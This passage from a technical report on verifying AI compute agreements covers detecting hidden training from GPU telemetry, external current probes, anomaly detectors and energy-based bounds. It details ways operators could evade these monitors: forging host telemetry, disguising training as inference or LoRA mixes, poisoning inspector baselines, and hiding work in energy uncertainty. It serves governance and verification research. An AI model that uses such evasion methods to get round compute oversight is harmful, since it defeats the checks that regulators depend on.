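But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A chip that serves the same model all day produces similar readings all day, so if they resemble training in one window, they will probably resemble it in the next. The H100 test supports this, since the 101 configurations that overlapped with training did so because of the model, batch size or numerical format, none of which changes from minute to minute. Rahman and Tajdari accounted for this similarity by keeping all the windows of a run together, in either the training data or the test data.

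If half of the false alarms come from workloads that always look like training and the rest are random, requiring three alarms in a row would remove nearly all the random ones but leave about 151 chips falsely flagged every time. About 39% of alarms would then be correct. If all the false alarms were persistent, requiring repeated alarms would not help. Misses can also persist, because a disguise that works once may keep working.

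Persistent false alarms are at least easier to investigate. The 303 chips might all belong to one company serving one model, so a single inspection could clear them. The regulator could then add that workload to the classifier's examples, but training that resembles it might then be easier to hide.

The 3.06% rate may not hold in a working data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's workloads did not include inference for many simultaneous users, as in a large chatbot service. Chips that run only prefill, as in the data centres *HyPAIC* describes, are also likely candidates for persistent false alarms. A regulator would need to measure the rate on the workloads it expects to monitor before choosing a threshold.

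### Who controls the readings

All these results assume the readings are genuine. A cloud provider can read them from the host unless it uses *pass-through*, which assigns a whole GPU directly to a tenant's virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Monitoring GPU Performance* states that the hypervisor can't monitor such a GPU, so the provider would have to rely on readings from inside the tenant's machine.

When an operator controls all the software, the hardware must guarantee that the operator can't switch off or alter the chip's readings, or feed false data into the reporting channel. A better classifier can't replace either guarantee, because it would still be working from false data.

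No accelerator on sale appears to provide both guarantees. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with privileged access to the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current commercial GPUs. NVIDIA's recent chips can produce signed reports about themselves, but the contents listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* concern the chip's identity, its driver and firmware versions, and security settings such as whether secure boot is on. They include no power, memory or utilisation readings.

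Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that NVIDIA offers to data centres, checks each chip's firmware and collects power and temperature readings. The chip signs measurements that show whether its firmware is genuine, and the service checks them daily or on demand. The power and temperature readings come from a program on the operator's host, so an operator could pass the firmware check and still send false readings.

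*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that NVIDIA's GPUs already have a signing key, derived from a secret fused into the chip. To produce signed readings, the firmware would also have to collect them without passing them through the host, and sign them together with a fresh number from the verifier so that old readings can't be replayed. *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* points out that nothing currently obliges NVIDIA or AMD to build this.

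## Measuring a GPU's supply current from outside

A verifier who can't trust the operator's software can record the current in the GPU's power cable with an external sensor, rather than wait for chip makers to add signed readings to their chips. Two studies from late 2026 tried this on the same model of GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp used the current to distinguish training from other work, while Kimpson used it to check whether the work matched the operator's declaration.

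### How the probe works

A current produces a magnetic field around the wire that carries it. Both studies picked up this field with a Rogowski coil, a flexible winding that loops around the cable. When the current changes, the field changes too and induces a voltage in the coil:

V = M × dI/dt

Here dI/dt is the rate at which the current changes, and M depends on the coil's dimensions and number of turns. Adding up the voltage over time recovers the shape of the current. The coil opens at one end, so an engineer can fit it around a live cable without cutting the cable. The coil must enclose only the positive wires, because the current returning to the power supply produces an opposite field that would cancel the signal.

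A steady current induces no voltage in the coil, so the coil can't detect it. The probe in both studies responds only to fluctuations faster than 34 cycles a second, so it can't measure a chip's average power. However, it detects changes that last a millisecond or less, which are far too brief to register in the driver's power readings.

The operator's software can alter this recording only by changing what the chip does. It can't return a false number or replay an old recording, because the verifier owns the probe and the computer that stores its output. The same is true of a tenant's software, so a cloud company could use a probe to monitor pass-through GPUs, which its hypervisor can't monitor. Someone who can reach the cable may still be able to interfere with the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore expect that a regulator would need tamper-resistant equipment and probably continuous on-site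 monitoring.

Physical measurements of this kind have mostly helped attackers recover the structure and weights of neural networks, but defenders have used them too. In *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2023) put a voltage sensor on the same board as an accelerator and detected attacks on the models running there, such as inputs designed to cause mistakes, with 94% accuracy. But an operator might reasonably worry that an inspector's probe would reveal trade secrets as well as the type of workload.

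### Why the optimiser update leaves a dip

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports on-chip power readings from 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and 405 runs of inference. During fine-tuning, the forward pass appeared as a short stretch of high power and the backward pass as a longer, more uneven one. Power also fell sharply whenever training paused to save a copy of the weights. During continuous inference, power swung between prefill and decode but did not drop as deeply.

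Those readings came every 100 milliseconds, which is too slow to follow a brief optimiser update. In the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect, the update took up about 1% of a five-second recording, or 50 milliseconds.

The weight update stands out because it makes little use of the chip's arithmetic units. For each weight, the chip reads the existing value, the calculated change and often some running averages from earlier steps, then performs a few operations and writes the results back. Memory speed therefore limits the update, as it does decode. The coil's signal is weaker than during the forward and backward passes, and slow fluctuations make up more of it. Because the coil does not detect steady current, the weaker signal means that the current is fluctuating less, and the chip's average power may not fall as far.

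### Telling training from inference in five seconds

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their probe around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 NVL, a data-centre GPU. They recorded each of 17 language models (4 to 21 billion parameters) ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training. Another 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI conditions, including an idle chip, for a total of 930. Each recording lasted five seconds, with about ten million samples a second.

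Like Rahman and Tajdari's, this classifier uses two random forests in turn. Of its 30 features, 22 describe how the signal is distributed between slow and fast fluctuations, and none depends on the signal's absolute strength. The classifier correctly labelled 97% of recordings from models it had not been trained on, compared with the 55% that would have been correct if every recording had been labelled "training".

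In these tests, the inference jobs only processed batches of text, which were the same size as the training batches. This was a hard test because both jobs included the same forward pass. But the recordings didn't include decode, the step that generates a reply, which is a large part of the work of any chatbot service.

Accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, to 38,000 samples a second. A verifier could therefore use cheaper equipment. It might also agree to record only the lower-frequency part of the signal, which could partly address an operator's concerns about trade secrets, though the study didn't test how much such a recording would reveal.

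The researchers then made 680 recordings of disguised training, ten for each combination of four disguises and 17 models. The table gives the share they detected, as 95% confidence intervals across the models. In the middle column, the classifier had examples of the other three disguises but not of the one being tested.

| Class of disguise | Classifier built without disguised examples | Tested disguise left out | Disguise included, tested model left out |
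|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimiser update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the work | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference, with the added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

Unfamiliar disguises hindered the classifier more than unfamiliar models did. The hardest case was LoRA fine-tuning mixed with inference, which had also given Rahman and Tajdari the most trouble. The classifier calculates its features over the whole five seconds, so a 50-millisecond update barely changes them.

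The added rule searches for the update directly. It measures the depth of the deepest dip in the strength of the signal:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median over the recording)

If the median strength is 100 and the lowest average is 32, the depth is 0.68, which was typical of this disguise. The threshold was 0.32 for the classifier in the middle column. An idle pause can also produce a deep dip, so the rule also requires more than half of the signal at that moment to be slower than 10,000 cycles a second. An optimiser update meets this requirement, but an idle chip produces mostly faster noise.

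The rule added no false alarms on Gargiulo and Kulp's 930 ordinary recordings because they chose its threshold to ensure that. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule did add some false alarms. They also designed it after seeing this disguise, and did not test it against an operator who knew about the rule.

How much these disguises slowed training varied with the model. The hardest disguise reduced training speed by 62–69% on three of the four models timed, but by only 34% on the largest, GPT-OSS 20B. With a 34% reduction, a developer would need about one and a half times as long to train on the same number of tokens. LoRA also restricts what the developer can change, so it suits adapting an existing model better than building a new one.

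### Comparing the work with its declaration

For a classifier like this one, the verifier needs examples of what the operator might do. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that this would work against a government. The operator's models, software or even chips might differ from those in the examples, and an operator who can run any code might make training resemble inference by accepting, say, a 20% slowdown.

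Their alternative is to give inspectors temporary access to the code. The inspectors confirm that the chips are doing permitted work and record a baseline, for instance for one model running on 128 GPUs. After they leave, the verifier monitors only physical measurements and investigates any departure from the baseline. The operator gives up less privacy than under permanent inspection. For example, inspectors could record the baseline while a model answers questions about sport. If the subject makes little difference to the signal, the same baseline would also work when the model answers questions about national security.

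Kimpson tested this idea on a single H200 NVL, recording 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. Kimpson tried five groups of methods for disguising training, which involved either sharing the chip with permitted inference or changing the training's timing or power.

The detector is an *isolation forest*, a method for finding unusual items. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features for each. Each tree picks a feature at random and splits the windows at a random value between the feature's lowest and highest. It repeats this within each group until every window is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. An unusual window takes fewer splits to isolate than one that resembles many others. Suppose nine windows have values from 1 to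 2 for some feature, and a tenth has a value of 10. A random split between 1 and 10 has an eight in nine chance of falling between 2 and 10, which would isolate the tenth window in one step.

To score a new window, the software follows it through all 500 trees and averages the number of cuts, h:

s = 2^(−h/c)

Here c is the average number of cuts expected for a sample of that size, so a window that needs an average number of cuts scores 0.5, and a more unusual one scores closer to 1. Kimpson built the forest only from permitted work, then set the alarm threshold at 0.629, the score exceeded by 5% of windows in separate recordings of decode and idling. With the software's default samples of 256 windows, c is about 10.2, so the alarm flags a window if the trees isolate it in fewer than about seven cuts on average.

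The forest flagged at least 99.9% of windows in every group of disguised training, although the data used to fit it included no examples of training. These windows came from the recordings that Kimpson used to develop the method. On a separate test day, the forest falsely flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones.

For continuous monitoring, a new five-second window starts every second. An alarm begins when three of five consecutive windows are flagged, and ends after five unflagged windows in a row. A single flagged window therefore does not raise an alarm, but a short disturbance still could, because the windows overlap and one second of unusual current appears in about five of them.

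On the test day, Kimpson hid short episodes of training within permitted inference by alternating between the two. The monitor found all 188 complete episodes, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began. For those that raised a new alarm, the median delay was 3 seconds. The monitor still found every episode when the rule was changed to anything from two flagged windows in three to five in five.

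The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm came while it was idle. There were no false alarms during decode, which lasted only 0.475 hours. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of F an hour, the chance of seeing none in that time is

e^(−0.475F)

This equals 5% when F is about 6.3, so the test can't rule out six false alarms an hour on every busy chip. The test day also included no prefill. The result is good evidence that the monitor finds this kind of hidden training, but weak evidence of how often it would send inspectors to an honest data centre.

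### What an alarm means

For comparison, Kimpson built a classifier from labelled examples of training and permitted work on the same GPU. It also found all 188 episodes, and its weakest result on individual windows was 76%, for a training run with altered timing. So the isolation forest was only slightly more accurate, and its main advantage is needing no examples of training.

The classifier was trained on examples from the chip it monitored. To test classifiers without such examples, Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's from their published recordings and applied them to the new recordings. The version trained without disguised examples wrongly flagged 2.4% of prefill windows, but missed one of three runs in which training and inference ran side by side. The version trained with disguised examples caught all three runs but flagged every window of permitted prefill. A verifier could not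 have predicted either result from the data used to build the classifiers.

Some of these errors may have arisen because the two studies sampled and filtered the signal differently. The rebuilt classifier was also only 91% accurate on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, compared with their 97%. But both sets of recordings came from the same model of GPU, so transfer between different GPU models could be harder.

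A baseline recorded on the monitored chip doesn't have to transfer from another chip, but inspectors need access to the monitored chip to record it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes recording permitted work on the verifier's own hardware instead. This would be less intrusive, but the baseline would then have to transfer to the monitored chip.

A classifier flags work that looks like training, while the isolation forest flags work that doesn't look like the declared work. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI computing, when the classifier raised no alarm. The monitor also flagged training that discarded every update and so produced no new model. Its score doesn't help distinguish training from non-AI work, because both scored in almost the same range.

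Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation. The alarm could work under a treaty that requires operators to declare everything they run. It would be a poor fit for a cloud company because customers can start new kinds of work at any time. A classifier is more suitable there, even though it may miss work that is disguised in an unfamiliar way.

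### When the baseline is wrong

The isolation forest's baseline has two parts. The *fitting set* contains the recordings used to build the forest, and the *threshold set* contains those used to decide how high a score must be to count as unusual. Kimpson tested the effect of changing each part.

| Change to the baseline | Effect on hidden training | Effect on declared work |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 188 episodes found | One false alarm, on idle |
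| Idle and prefill missing from both sets | Side-by-side training still flagged | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Idle missing from the fitting set but present in the threshold set | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| Training makes up 5% of the threshold set | One side-by-side run missed completely | No alarms |
| Training makes up 7% of the fitting set | Full fine-tuning missed completely | No alarms |

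When a declared workload is missing from both sets, the monitor raises false alarms whenever that workload runs, so the verifier soon learns that something is wrong. In the other three cases, the monitor misses training without raising an alarm on honest work, so an inspector who judged it only by its false alarms would think it was working well.

Inspectors could cause the silent failure involving idle without anyone cheating, by forgetting to include idle recordings in the set used to build the forest. A forest built only from decode recordings scores idling as highly unusual. If the threshold set includes idle recordings, the threshold rises to accommodate them, in this case to 0.786, and hidden training then scores below it and goes undetected.

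An operator could also corrupt the baseline deliberately by training while the inspectors record it. The threshold is the score that 5% of the threshold set exceeds. Once training makes up about 5% of that set, the threshold falls among the scores for training, and similar training can pass. Eighteen windows of training, or about 90 seconds of current, were enough.

Training in the fitting set has a different effect, because the forest then treats it as ordinary. The damage depended on the type of training. About four minutes of full fine-tuning in the fitting set hid other full fine-tuning, but the monitor still flagged all LoRA training. To hide the hardest side-by-side run, training had to make up 60% of the fitting set.

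Kimpson's main remedy is for the verifier to witness the recordings and make sure the operator can't train during them. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they compare warheads with a template, since they first have to establish that the template is genuine. For AI chips, Scher and Thiergart leave open how much access inspectors need to be confident that the code they have read is the code running. They suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with limited communication home, so that they can't pass on what they learn.

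The recordings should also cover several sessions. In a small additional test, baselines drawn from about four minutes of a single run flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% from the rest of the same run. The full baseline, recorded on several days, flagged five of 850 decode windows. Each was the first window of its run, so the monitor might need to allow for start-up.

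Finally, the verifier needs to test the monitor with work that should raise an alarm. Ordinary training exposes the failure involving idle, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of it. But it doesn't expose a threshold that an operator has raised with a small amount of training. In that case the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the side-by-side run completely. The test work therefore has to resemble permitted work as closely as well-disguised work would. The verifier should choose it, because an operator could pick work so conspicuous that even a faulty monitor would flag it.

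The verifier can build the detector without examples of forbidden work, but still needs some convincingly disguised examples to test it, which reduces the advantage.

### One chip and a short list of permitted work

Both studies used a single H200, so neither tested one probe on several GPUs at once. The coil was around the auxiliary power cable, so it missed the current the chip draws through its slot in the server. Kimpson's recorder also lacked the filter that normally prevents very fast fluctuations from appearing as slower ones. These false slow fluctuations hardly affected the recordings of training, but they may have dominated the recordings of the idle chip, which were used to help set the threshold.

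Large training runs may also look different. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every recording of training contained at least one complete optimiser update, shrinking the workload where necessary. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a training step for Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B took 6.2 seconds. At that rate, roughly one five-second window in five would contain no complete update. Longer windows would solve this, but a brief update would then be an even smaller part of each. Kimpson's model has less than a two-thousandth of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters, so the study provides little direct evidence about training on that scale.

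The short list of permitted work is probably a bigger limitation. A commercial data centre may serve dozens of models, with traffic that varies through the day, and inspectors would have to record a new baseline for every workload with a different signal. Kimpson did not test how the method's accuracy, or the effort it requires, changes as the list grows. *ShadowScope* handles variable programs by dividing its reference recording into segments and checking each one separately. But this requires adding markers to the program, which suits an owner looking for intruders better than an inspector who distrusts the operator.

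The problem is even harder under rules that restrict only large training runs, because a complete baseline would have to include small ones. Kimpson found that a small amount of full fine-tuning in the fitting set was enough to hide further full fine-tuning. A monitor with permitted fine-tuning in its baseline would probably accept forbidden fine-tuning too, so the verifier would need another way to measure how much fine-tuning had taken place.

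The margin was narrow even with only three permitted workloads. The lowest score for the hardest side-by-side run was 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. Kimpson recalculated the threshold from random resamples of the same recordings and got values as high as 0.641, which would reduce the margin to 0.017.

Kimpson didn't adjust any of the disguises to exploit that gap, and didn't test LoRA mixed with inference, the hardest disguise to detect in both earlier studies. An operator could buy the same probe and practise on its own chips before the inspectors arrived. Nobody has yet measured how much training would slow down if it had to imitate a permitted workload closely enough to pass as one.

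## How much hidden computation an energy reading can rule out

To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, a verifier needs to know how much computation a chip did as well as what kind. Energy looks like a natural measure, because every operation uses some and a meter outside the chip can record the total.

Energy readings give a fairly good estimate of computation when the operator is honest. *flop around and find out llm training workload size* estimated the number of operations in 88 small training configurations from the reported power of two NVIDIA V100s, an older data-centre GPU. After calibration on two-thirds of the configurations, the estimates for the rest had a median error of 12.9%. Adding memory activity and traffic between the GPUs as inputs raised the error to 15.1%, while a small neural network reduced it to 10.4%. When the researcher tried to fool the estimators, the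 strongest strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single case under-reported the operations by 41%.

But every run used the same 16-bit number format, and none of the strategies involved choosing numbers that take less energy to multiply. An operator who controls the software can change both. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much work such an operator could hide from a perfect energy meter. For NVIDIA's A100, they found that the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in its declared format.

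### One reading, many workloads

Their model of a chip's power has two parts:

P = r × F + P₀

P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy each operation uses. P₀ is the overhead, the power used by everything else, such as transistor leakage, idle circuits and cooling.

Suppose the meter shows 300 watts, of which 100 are overhead. The other 200 watts could power 100 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, or 200 trillion at 1 picojoule each. The second workload does twice as much computation, but the meter reading is the same.

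The energy per operation varies because a chip's circuits use energy mainly when they switch. The power that goes into switching is

αCV²f

where C is the capacitance of the circuits, which sets how much charge each switch moves, α is the fraction of that capacitance that switches in a clock cycle, V is the voltage, and f is the number of clock cycles a second. If the chip completes N operations per cycle, then F = N × f, and dividing the switching power by F gives

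r = αCV²/N

The clock frequency cancels out, so running the chip more slowly does not in itself reduce the energy per operation. However, a slower clock usually allows a lower voltage, and the energy per operation scales with the square of the voltage. Voltages on modern accelerators vary by roughly 10% either side of one volt, which changes the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

The operator also controls the other terms. The numbers being multiplied determine how many circuits switch. The number format determines how much circuitry each operation needs and how many operations fit in a cycle. Fetching data from the chip's main memory switches more circuits than fetching it from the small memories near the arithmetic units. An outside power meter can't measure these effects separately.

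Kimpson and colleagues use the total energy over a period and ignore the shape of the power trace. In their model, r and P₀ can change freely from moment to moment, so a rise in power could come from more operations or from operations that each use more energy. The shape therefore adds no information about how many operations ran in total. Real chips can't change their power quite so freely, and a verifier with a good model of their constraints could probably learn more from the full trace.

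### The energy limit and the capacity limit

Suppose the operator declares D operations. The verifier knows that honest work of this kind uses between rₘᵢₙ and rₘₐₓ of energy per operation, but not where in that range this run falls. To avoid accusing an honest operator, the verifier has to accept any total up to D × rₘₐₓ plus the highest plausible energy overhead.

A dishonest operator can run the declared work at rₘᵢₙ and keep the overhead as low as possible. The energy left over for hidden work is then

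(rₘₐₓ − rₘᵢₙ) × D + ΔE₀

where ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead energy for the period. If each hidden operation costs at least q, dividing this spare energy by q gives the most hidden operations the operator can afford.

To make the result comparable between chips, Kimpson and colleagues divide it by M, the number of operations the chip could do in the same period at full speed in the declared format. They write h for D/M, the share of this capacity that the declared work uses. The energy limit on hidden work, as a fraction of M, is then

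βₑₙ(h) = s × h + b

with

s = (rₘₐₓ − rₘᵢₙ)/q

b = ΔE₀/(q × M)

The slope s is the uncertainty about the energy a declared operation uses, divided by the energy a hidden operation uses. The constant b is the amount of hidden work the operator could run on the overhead energy alone, even on a chip with no declared work.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. The hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work, and γ (gamma) is the ratio of the two formats' top speeds. So the capacity limit is

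(1 − h) × γ

Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the bound β(h) is the smaller of the two. The energy limit rises with declared use, because more honest work gives more room for uncertainty about its cost. The capacity limit falls, because more honest work leaves less time. The worst case for the verifier is where the two lines cross:

h* = (γ − b)/(s + γ)

β* = γ(s + b)/(s + γ)

These formulas hold when b is less than γ. If b is at least γ, the uncertain overhead alone could account for the energy of as much hidden work as the chip can physically do. The worst case is then a chip with no declared work, and β* equals γ.

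### One hour on an A100

In the main example, the declared work uses fp16, a 16-bit floating-point format common in AI, and the hidden work uses int8, which stores each number as an 8-bit integer. A declared operation costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and a hidden one at least 0.51. The overhead can vary by 41.2 watts. According to NVIDIA, the A100's top speed is 312 trillion fp16 operations a second and 624 trillion in int8, so γ is 2. The length of the period cancels out of b, which gives

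s = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2/(0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

The lines cross at a declared use of 42%.

Over one hour, the chip could do at most about 1.12 × 10¹⁸ fp16 operations. The operator declares 42% of that, or 4.7 × 10¹⁷. These operations use between about 520,000 and 1,030,000 joules, depending on the energy each one requires, which leaves roughly 515,000 joules unexplained. The overhead adds another 148,000 joules. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the combined energy is enough for 1.3 × 10¹⁸ hidden operations. They would fit in the 35 minutes left after the chip completes the declared work at top speed.

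The result can exceed 1 because M counts operations at fp16 speed and the hidden work runs twice as fast. A value of 1.16 means the energy reading can't rule out 1.16 times as many hidden operations as the chip could do in a full hour of fp16 work.

When declared use is above 42%, the capacity limit is lower than the energy limit, so the energy reading rules out no more hidden computation than the chip's speed already does. Below 42%, the reading does rule out more, but even a chip declared completely idle could secretly use 26% of its capacity, because the verifier doesn't know exactly how much power an idle chip should draw.

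The choice of format may matter more on newer chips. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports about 1,930 trillion operations a second on Blackwell in 16-bit format and 7,700 trillion in a 4-bit format, so γ could be about 4. If everything else stayed at the A100's values, β* would rise to about 1.56. This figure is only an illustration, because Blackwell's energy use will differ and a 4-bit operation is usually less useful than a 16-bit one.

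### Measuring the energy costs

Kimpson and colleagues first measured how much energy each declared operation used. They multiplied matrices of a fixed size on one A100 in 60 ways, combining five number formats, two arrangements of the data in memory and six kinds of numbers. The matrices' dimensions determine the number of operations, so the researchers could divide the energy used by an exact count.

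Across all the formats, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25. Most of this variation came from the number format, which changed the energy by a factor of 13.5 when other conditions stayed the same. The values of the numbers changed it by a factor of 1.88, and their arrangement in memory by 1.04. Memory would probably matter much more for a workload such as decode, which fetches a lot of data per operation. The 1.10–2.19 range covers only fp16, so the headline result assumes that the verifier can check the declared format.

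The values matter so much because multiplying by zero leaves most of the circuits unchanged, while constantly changing bits make them switch. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes two other studies that found the same effect. In 2022, Bhalachandra and colleagues multiplied matrices of the same size on an A100, using either fixed or random values. With random values, the chip drew 67% more power and ran about 4% slower. In 2024, Gregersen and colleagues found power differences approaching 40% with no consistent difference in running time. A verifier therefore can't rely on timing to detect when an operator has switched to values that require less power.

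To estimate the overhead, Kimpson and colleagues measured the chip's power draw in five idle states, five times each. The readings ranged from 62.9 watts, on a cold chip with no program loaded, to 96.2 watts, immediately after heavy work. To allow for errors in the chip's energy counter, they lowered the bottom of this range by 5% and raised the top by 5%. The difference between the two adjusted figures is the 41.2 watts.

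Measuring the energy used per hidden operation required a different method, because dividing total energy by total operations would have attributed some of the chip's baseline power to the hidden work. The experiment ran the same fp16 job in a series of ten-second periods, with more hidden work added each time. Total energy rose in an almost perfectly straight line, by 0.53 picojoules for each extra int8 operation and 0.77 for each extra fp16 operation. To be cautious, the analysis used the lower ends of the confidence intervals, 0.51 and 0.76.

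All these readings came from the chip's own energy counter, which is reasonable in a laboratory where nobody is cheating. A real verifier would need an external meter, which would also measure power-supply losses and perhaps the energy used for cooling. Both would add to the uncertainty about overhead and so raise the bound. The coil used in the supply-current experiments couldn't serve as this meter because it can't detect steady current.

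The cloud platform also prevented the researchers from setting the chip's clock, so they never measured the effect of voltage. An operator who could change the clock might reduce the energy used by the declared work below 1.10 picojoules, and possibly reduce the energy used by the hidden work too, which would again raise the bound.

Other choices favour the operator. The calculation assumes that the chip reaches its published top speeds. At the speeds the researchers achieved, γ was only 1.25 and β* fell to 0.91. The calculation also assumes that declared and hidden work can both be at their most energy-efficient in the same period that overhead is at its lowest, which may not be possible.

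To find out how much an operator could hide, Kimpson and colleagues built a schedule that passed the energy check while doing hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The schedule's declared use was about 22%, a level at which the formula allows up to 0.72. The true worst case for an A100 therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, at least within the range of conditions they measured.

### Lowering the bound

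More information about the declared work or the chip would narrow these ranges, as would stronger assumptions about what the operator is trying to hide. Each row of the table also includes the conditions from the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | What changes | β* |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared format | Starting point | 1.16 |
| The cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | Uncertainty per declared operation falls from 1.09 to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
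| Hidden work costs at least as much as the AI workloads measured | Minimum cost of a hidden operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so it was never cold | Uncertainty about overhead falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

The largest absolute reduction comes from re-running the declared work on the verifier's own hardware, which requires a record of what the operator ran. The verifier uses the actual numbers from that work and measures the energy consumed, so the operator can no longer pass off low-energy work as high-energy work. Kimpson cites this reduction as a reason to make operators declare what they run.

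The remaining 0.05 picojoules allows for differences between the verifier's chip and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s and found that the energy measurements agreed to within 2–3%. They didn't test other chip models. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, as it might be between chips from different manufacturers, the bound would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

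Re-running the work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed the operator used. Otherwise the unknown voltage brings back the factor of about 1.5, and the bound stays near 1. The chip could report its clock speed in a signed message, the data centre could lock the speed, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it from the chip's radio emissions. Kimpson and colleagues consider none of these methods ready for use, so for now a verifier can achieve only the bounds near the top of the table.

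The third row depends on the assumption that the operator wants to hide useful computation. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiments multiplied zeros, which computes nothing useful. To get a more realistic figure, the researchers took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, converted its main calculations to int8 and ran it on real text. Each operation used about 2.5 or 3.2 picojoules, depending on the layer's configuration, which is roughly five or six times as much as multiplying zeros. With the same spare energy, an operator could therefore hide far fewer of these operations.

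But two configurations of a single layer don't establish a minimum energy per operation for all useful computation. If an operator found a useful workload that used half as much energy per operation, the bound in that row would double to about 0.14. A verifier would have difficulty checking whether such a workload exists, because nobody declares the hidden work or hands it over for testing.

In the last row of the table, uncertainty about the overhead accounts for about 70% of the remaining bound. A trusted sensor that measured the overhead directly would reduce the bound to about 0.030.

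Another option is to assume the hidden work uses fp16 instead of int8. Kimpson and colleagues think this is realistic for someone training a frontier model, since they do not consider int8 viable for that. Hidden operations then use at least 0.76 picojoules each and run no faster than declared ones, so the bound falls from 1.16 to 0.66 in the first row and from 0.34 to 0.23 in the second.

These fractions allow a lot of hidden computation across a large cluster. If 10,000 A100s had separate meters and each chip hid 0.66 of its capacity, together they would do about 2 × 10¹⁸ hidden operations a second and pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in eight weeks. At 0.23, it would take 23 weeks. Real training would take longer because it wouldn't reach the chips' top speed, but the meters alone couldn't rule out a hidden training run of that size.

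A single meter for the whole building would be harder to interpret, because the operator could choose how to divide the declared work among the chips. Kimpson and colleagues do not calculate how much hidden computation such a meter could rule out.

### When the declared work never ran

Every figure so far assumes that nobody has forged the meter's reading and that the declared work ran. An energy meter can't confirm the second assumption, because it measures how much energy was used but not which computation used it.

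An operator who skipped the declared work could use the energy allowed for it on hidden work. In the one-hour example, the verifier has to accept up to 2.19 picojoules for each declared operation, plus the uncertain overhead. That is enough energy for hidden work equal to about 2.07 times the chip's fp16 capacity. The chip's int8 capacity is only 2 times its fp16 capacity, so the operator could run hidden work for the whole hour without raising an alarm.

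The verifier therefore needs separate evidence that the declared work happened, such as outputs that match when someone repeats the computation. If the verifier has to repeat some of the work anyway, it can use the same run to measure how much energy that work uses.

### Measuring quantity and recognising type

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier recognised training from a GPU's supply current with 97% accuracy. This is consistent with the energy bound, because recognising training doesn't require knowing how much energy the chip used. Like Kimpson's detector, the classifier ignores the overall strength of the signal.

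Suppose two chips are training models at the same average power, but one does twice as many operations, using half the energy for each. A classifier could correctly label both as training, because both still alternate between the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimiser update. The total energy would not show which chip had done more operations. If a third chip used the same total energy for inference, the pattern of its power draw could still distinguish it from the other two.

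An operator can defeat the energy check by making the declared work use less energy, without changing the order or timing of the hidden training, whereas defeating a classifier requires disturbing the training itself, which usually slows it down. A verifier who used both methods would probably leave less room for hidden training than the energy bound suggests, because the bound is calculated for hidden work of any form, but nobody has yet calculated how much less.

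A classifier can also give a rough upper limit on how much training a chip did. If it reliably shows that an A100 trained for only six hours, the chip can't have done more than six hours of training at top speed, or about 6.7 × 10¹⁸ fp16 operations. This limit depends on how reliably the classifier would have detected training in the other hours.

The difference matters most where a data centre is allowed to do a limited amount of training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, describe a detector that subtracts the average power before it searches for training's repeating cycle. They point out that it would also detect permitted fine-tuning and small training runs. To tell how large each run was, the verifier would have to use the energy total, which is a poor measure of the amount of computation when the operator is trying to mislead. Power measurements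 are therefore better suited to checking a ban on training than a limit on its size.

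## Detecting training in a data centre's power supply

A verifier can also put one power meter on the cable that feeds a rack or a whole building, which is less intrusive than a probe on every GPU. This meter is too slow to detect one chip's optimiser update, but it can record a slower pattern that appears when many chips train together.

### Why training has a rhythm

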